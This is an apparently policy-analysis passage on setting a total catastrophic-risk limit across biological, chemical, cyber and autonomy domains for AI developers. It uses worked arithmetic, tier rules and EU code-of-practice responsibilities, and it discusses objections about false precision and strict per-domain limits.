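Suppose a model would create a biological risk of 0.0035 a year without safeguards. If the only limit is a biological risk of 0.0004 a year, the safeguards may miss at most 0.0004 ÷ 0.0035, or 11.4%, of attempts. The biology team can calculate this without knowing the model's hacking ability.

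Under a total, the team also has to know how much of the total the other domains have used:

> biological risk allowed = 0.001 − 0.0001 − chemical risk − cyber risk − autonomy risk, but never more than 0.0004

The table keeps chemical risk at 0.00005 and autonomy risk at 0.0002, as in the last column of the worked example.

| Illustrative cyber risk | Biological risk allowed | Share of biological attempts that safeguards must stop |
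|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 88.6% |
| 0.00035 | 0.0003 | 91.4% |
| 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 92.9% |

If the biological safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the model passes in the first row and fails in the other two, even though its biological ability is the same in all three. A developer therefore can't set its capability thresholds one domain at a time. After a jump in hacking ability like GPT-6 Astra's, the developer would have to reconsider its biological threshold as well.

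The developer could respond by improving either set of safeguards or by limiting the model's abilities. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so capability is often the only thing they can change. They say a developer must pause development if it can't provide the protection that a level of capability requires.

Engineers would find it hard to plan around thresholds that move whenever the risk in another domain changes. One solution is to fix each domain's share of the total for six months, the same interval at which the EU's code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models. The code also requires companies to forecast when they will reach the next tier of each main risk. A company that expects its cyber risk to rise within six months could leave room for the increase when it sets the biological threshold.

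Another solution is a rule about which combinations of tiers are allowed. Suppose analysts define three tiers by capability and safeguards together, and estimate that a domain's yearly risk is at most 0.0001 in tier one, 0.0002 in tier two and 0.0004 in tier three. The total limit for the four domains is 0.0009. All four can therefore be in tier two, for a maximum of 0.0008. One can be in tier three if at least one of the others is in tier one, for a maximum of 0.0009. Two cannot be in tier three, because even with the others in tier one the maximum would be 0.001.

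This rule leads to the same results as the worked example. The developer fails before the overlap is settled, because the biological and autonomy risks are both in tier three, and passes afterwards, because autonomy is then in tier two. Staff could apply the rule at each release without making new probability estimates, and it would fit the code's requirement for measurable tiers. But the rule assumes that every domain is at the top of its tier, so some developers would fail even though their actual total was within the limit.

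Estimating each tier's risk is still the hard part, so a developer should be able to set a stricter threshold than the calculation suggests. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers also consider expert judgement and established principles of safe design, such as having backups and making systems fail safely.

### Who should be responsible for the total

A company may have a manager for the risk in each domain but nobody who manages the total. The EU's code requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility. In the arrangement it presumes sufficient for large companies, a board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them, and auditors check that the process works. None of the four responsibilities explicitly includes judging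 the overall risk.

The chief risk officer is the natural choice because, under this arrangement, that person can't also run research or products. An executive who wants to release a new coding model would be tempted to accept a doubtful overlap claim. The officer would also need better records than companies usually keep. Campos and colleagues propose a register that lists, for each risk, its owner and the remaining risk from the developer's riskiest model. A total limit would require another line covering all models and risks together.

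However, a developer can't fairly decide how large the total should be, because other people bear most of the risk. A regulator has a better claim to set it and has information that developers lack. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. They add that different government departments may hold the information about different hazards, so a regulator could end up with the same divisions as a company.

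The AI Office is better placed than most regulators because it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, and signatories must give it nearly unredacted reports on each model. It could compare these reports to look for risks that several companies share. For now, this would be difficult even within one domain. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and formats for biological evaluations. AIGI (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, also considers it hard to determine the overall risk from advanced AI, which systems contribute to it, and how they might interact.

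Several developers could instead hold one total jointly. They could then count a pathway that requires two companies' models only once, which no developer can do from its own records. But each would want the largest share of the total, and a company outside the agreement could add as much risk as the members had avoided. Competition law might also restrict agreements between rivals about what they release. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the risk they expect from competitors in their baselines, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

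The most workable division is probably for a regulator to set the industry's total, give each developer a share, and check the account that each developer keeps. Joint work could start with shared forecasts, which the EU's code already permits. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. A team with access to every domain's files could check claims about overlap as the developer made them.

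### What a breach should trigger

A developer that exceeds a domain limit has to reduce the risk in that domain, but one that exceeds only the total can choose where to reduce risk. Without the overlap, the developer in the example is 0.00005 over the total, so it could cut its biological risk by a seventh or its cyber risk by a quarter. If the total covers all its models, the developer could also retire an old model with weak safeguards to make room for a new one.

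Until the developer has done one of these things, it shouldn't release anything that adds to the risk. The EU's code similarly lets a company proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards, take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. A developer should leave a larger margin before releasing an open-weights model, because it can't recall the model afterward.

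A result close to the limit, on either side, needs a closer look. Some responses that Koessler and colleagues suggest would suit such cases. The developer might have to notify its board or the regulator, which could have the power to refuse permission, or carry out deeper evaluations with outside testers. A regulator could require its own approval for any release with an estimated total between half and twice the limit, and prohibit releases above that range. Totals of 0.0009 and 0.00105 would then lead to the same review, so the developer would gain less from a doubtful claim of overlap.

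The code also helps keep such a claim under review, because a company's report must explain why the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. A developer that passes because of an overlap should list the loss of that overlap as one of those conditions. If the autonomy team later removed the shared pathway from its estimate, the developer would have to update the report and could no longer deduct the overlap.

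### Is the total false precision?

A critic could say that the difference between 0.00105 and 0.001 is meaningless when estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, and that adding the estimates only makes guesses look like measurements. In the example, whether the developer passes depends on amounts far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the domains.

This is a strong objection to an automatic pass or fail close to the limit, and it is the main reason for the review range. But it also applies to numerical domain limits, since a biological estimate of 0.00035 is only an eighth below its limit of 0.0004. Verbal ratings don't avoid the problem either, because a company that rates three risks "moderate" and calls the overall risk acceptable has still judged their sum, and outsiders can't check that judgement.

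A rough total can also be useful. In the example, it shows that the developer has little room left under the limit, that biological and autonomy risk make up most of the total, and that the result depends on one shared pathway. If the total were 0.005, the true risk could be within the limit only if the estimates were too high overall by a factor of at least five.

### Does the total add anything to strict domain limits?

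The other objection is that a regulator could drop the total and make the domain limits stricter. With 0.0009 available for four domains, each would get a limit of 0.000225. If every domain met its limit, the total, including the residual allowance, couldn't exceed 0.001. The developer wouldn't need to document overlaps, and an improvement in hacking ability wouldn't change the biological threshold.

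The arithmetic is correct if the teams miss no pathways, but the developer loses flexibility. Once the overlap is settled, the developer in the example has a total risk of 0.0009, which is within the limit, but its biological risk of 0.00035 would be more than 50% above the stricter limit. It would have to reduce that risk or withdraw a model, even though most of its chemical allowance was unused. Setting unequal limits would help only until the mix of risks changed.

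The regulator also still needs a total if it uses the stricter limits, because it has to choose the total before it can calculate them. If it doesn't trust the estimates enough to let developers trade one risk for another, it should use the stricter limits. But it should also publish the total, so that if it later adds a fifth domain, everyone can see whether it has lowered the other four limits to stay within that total.
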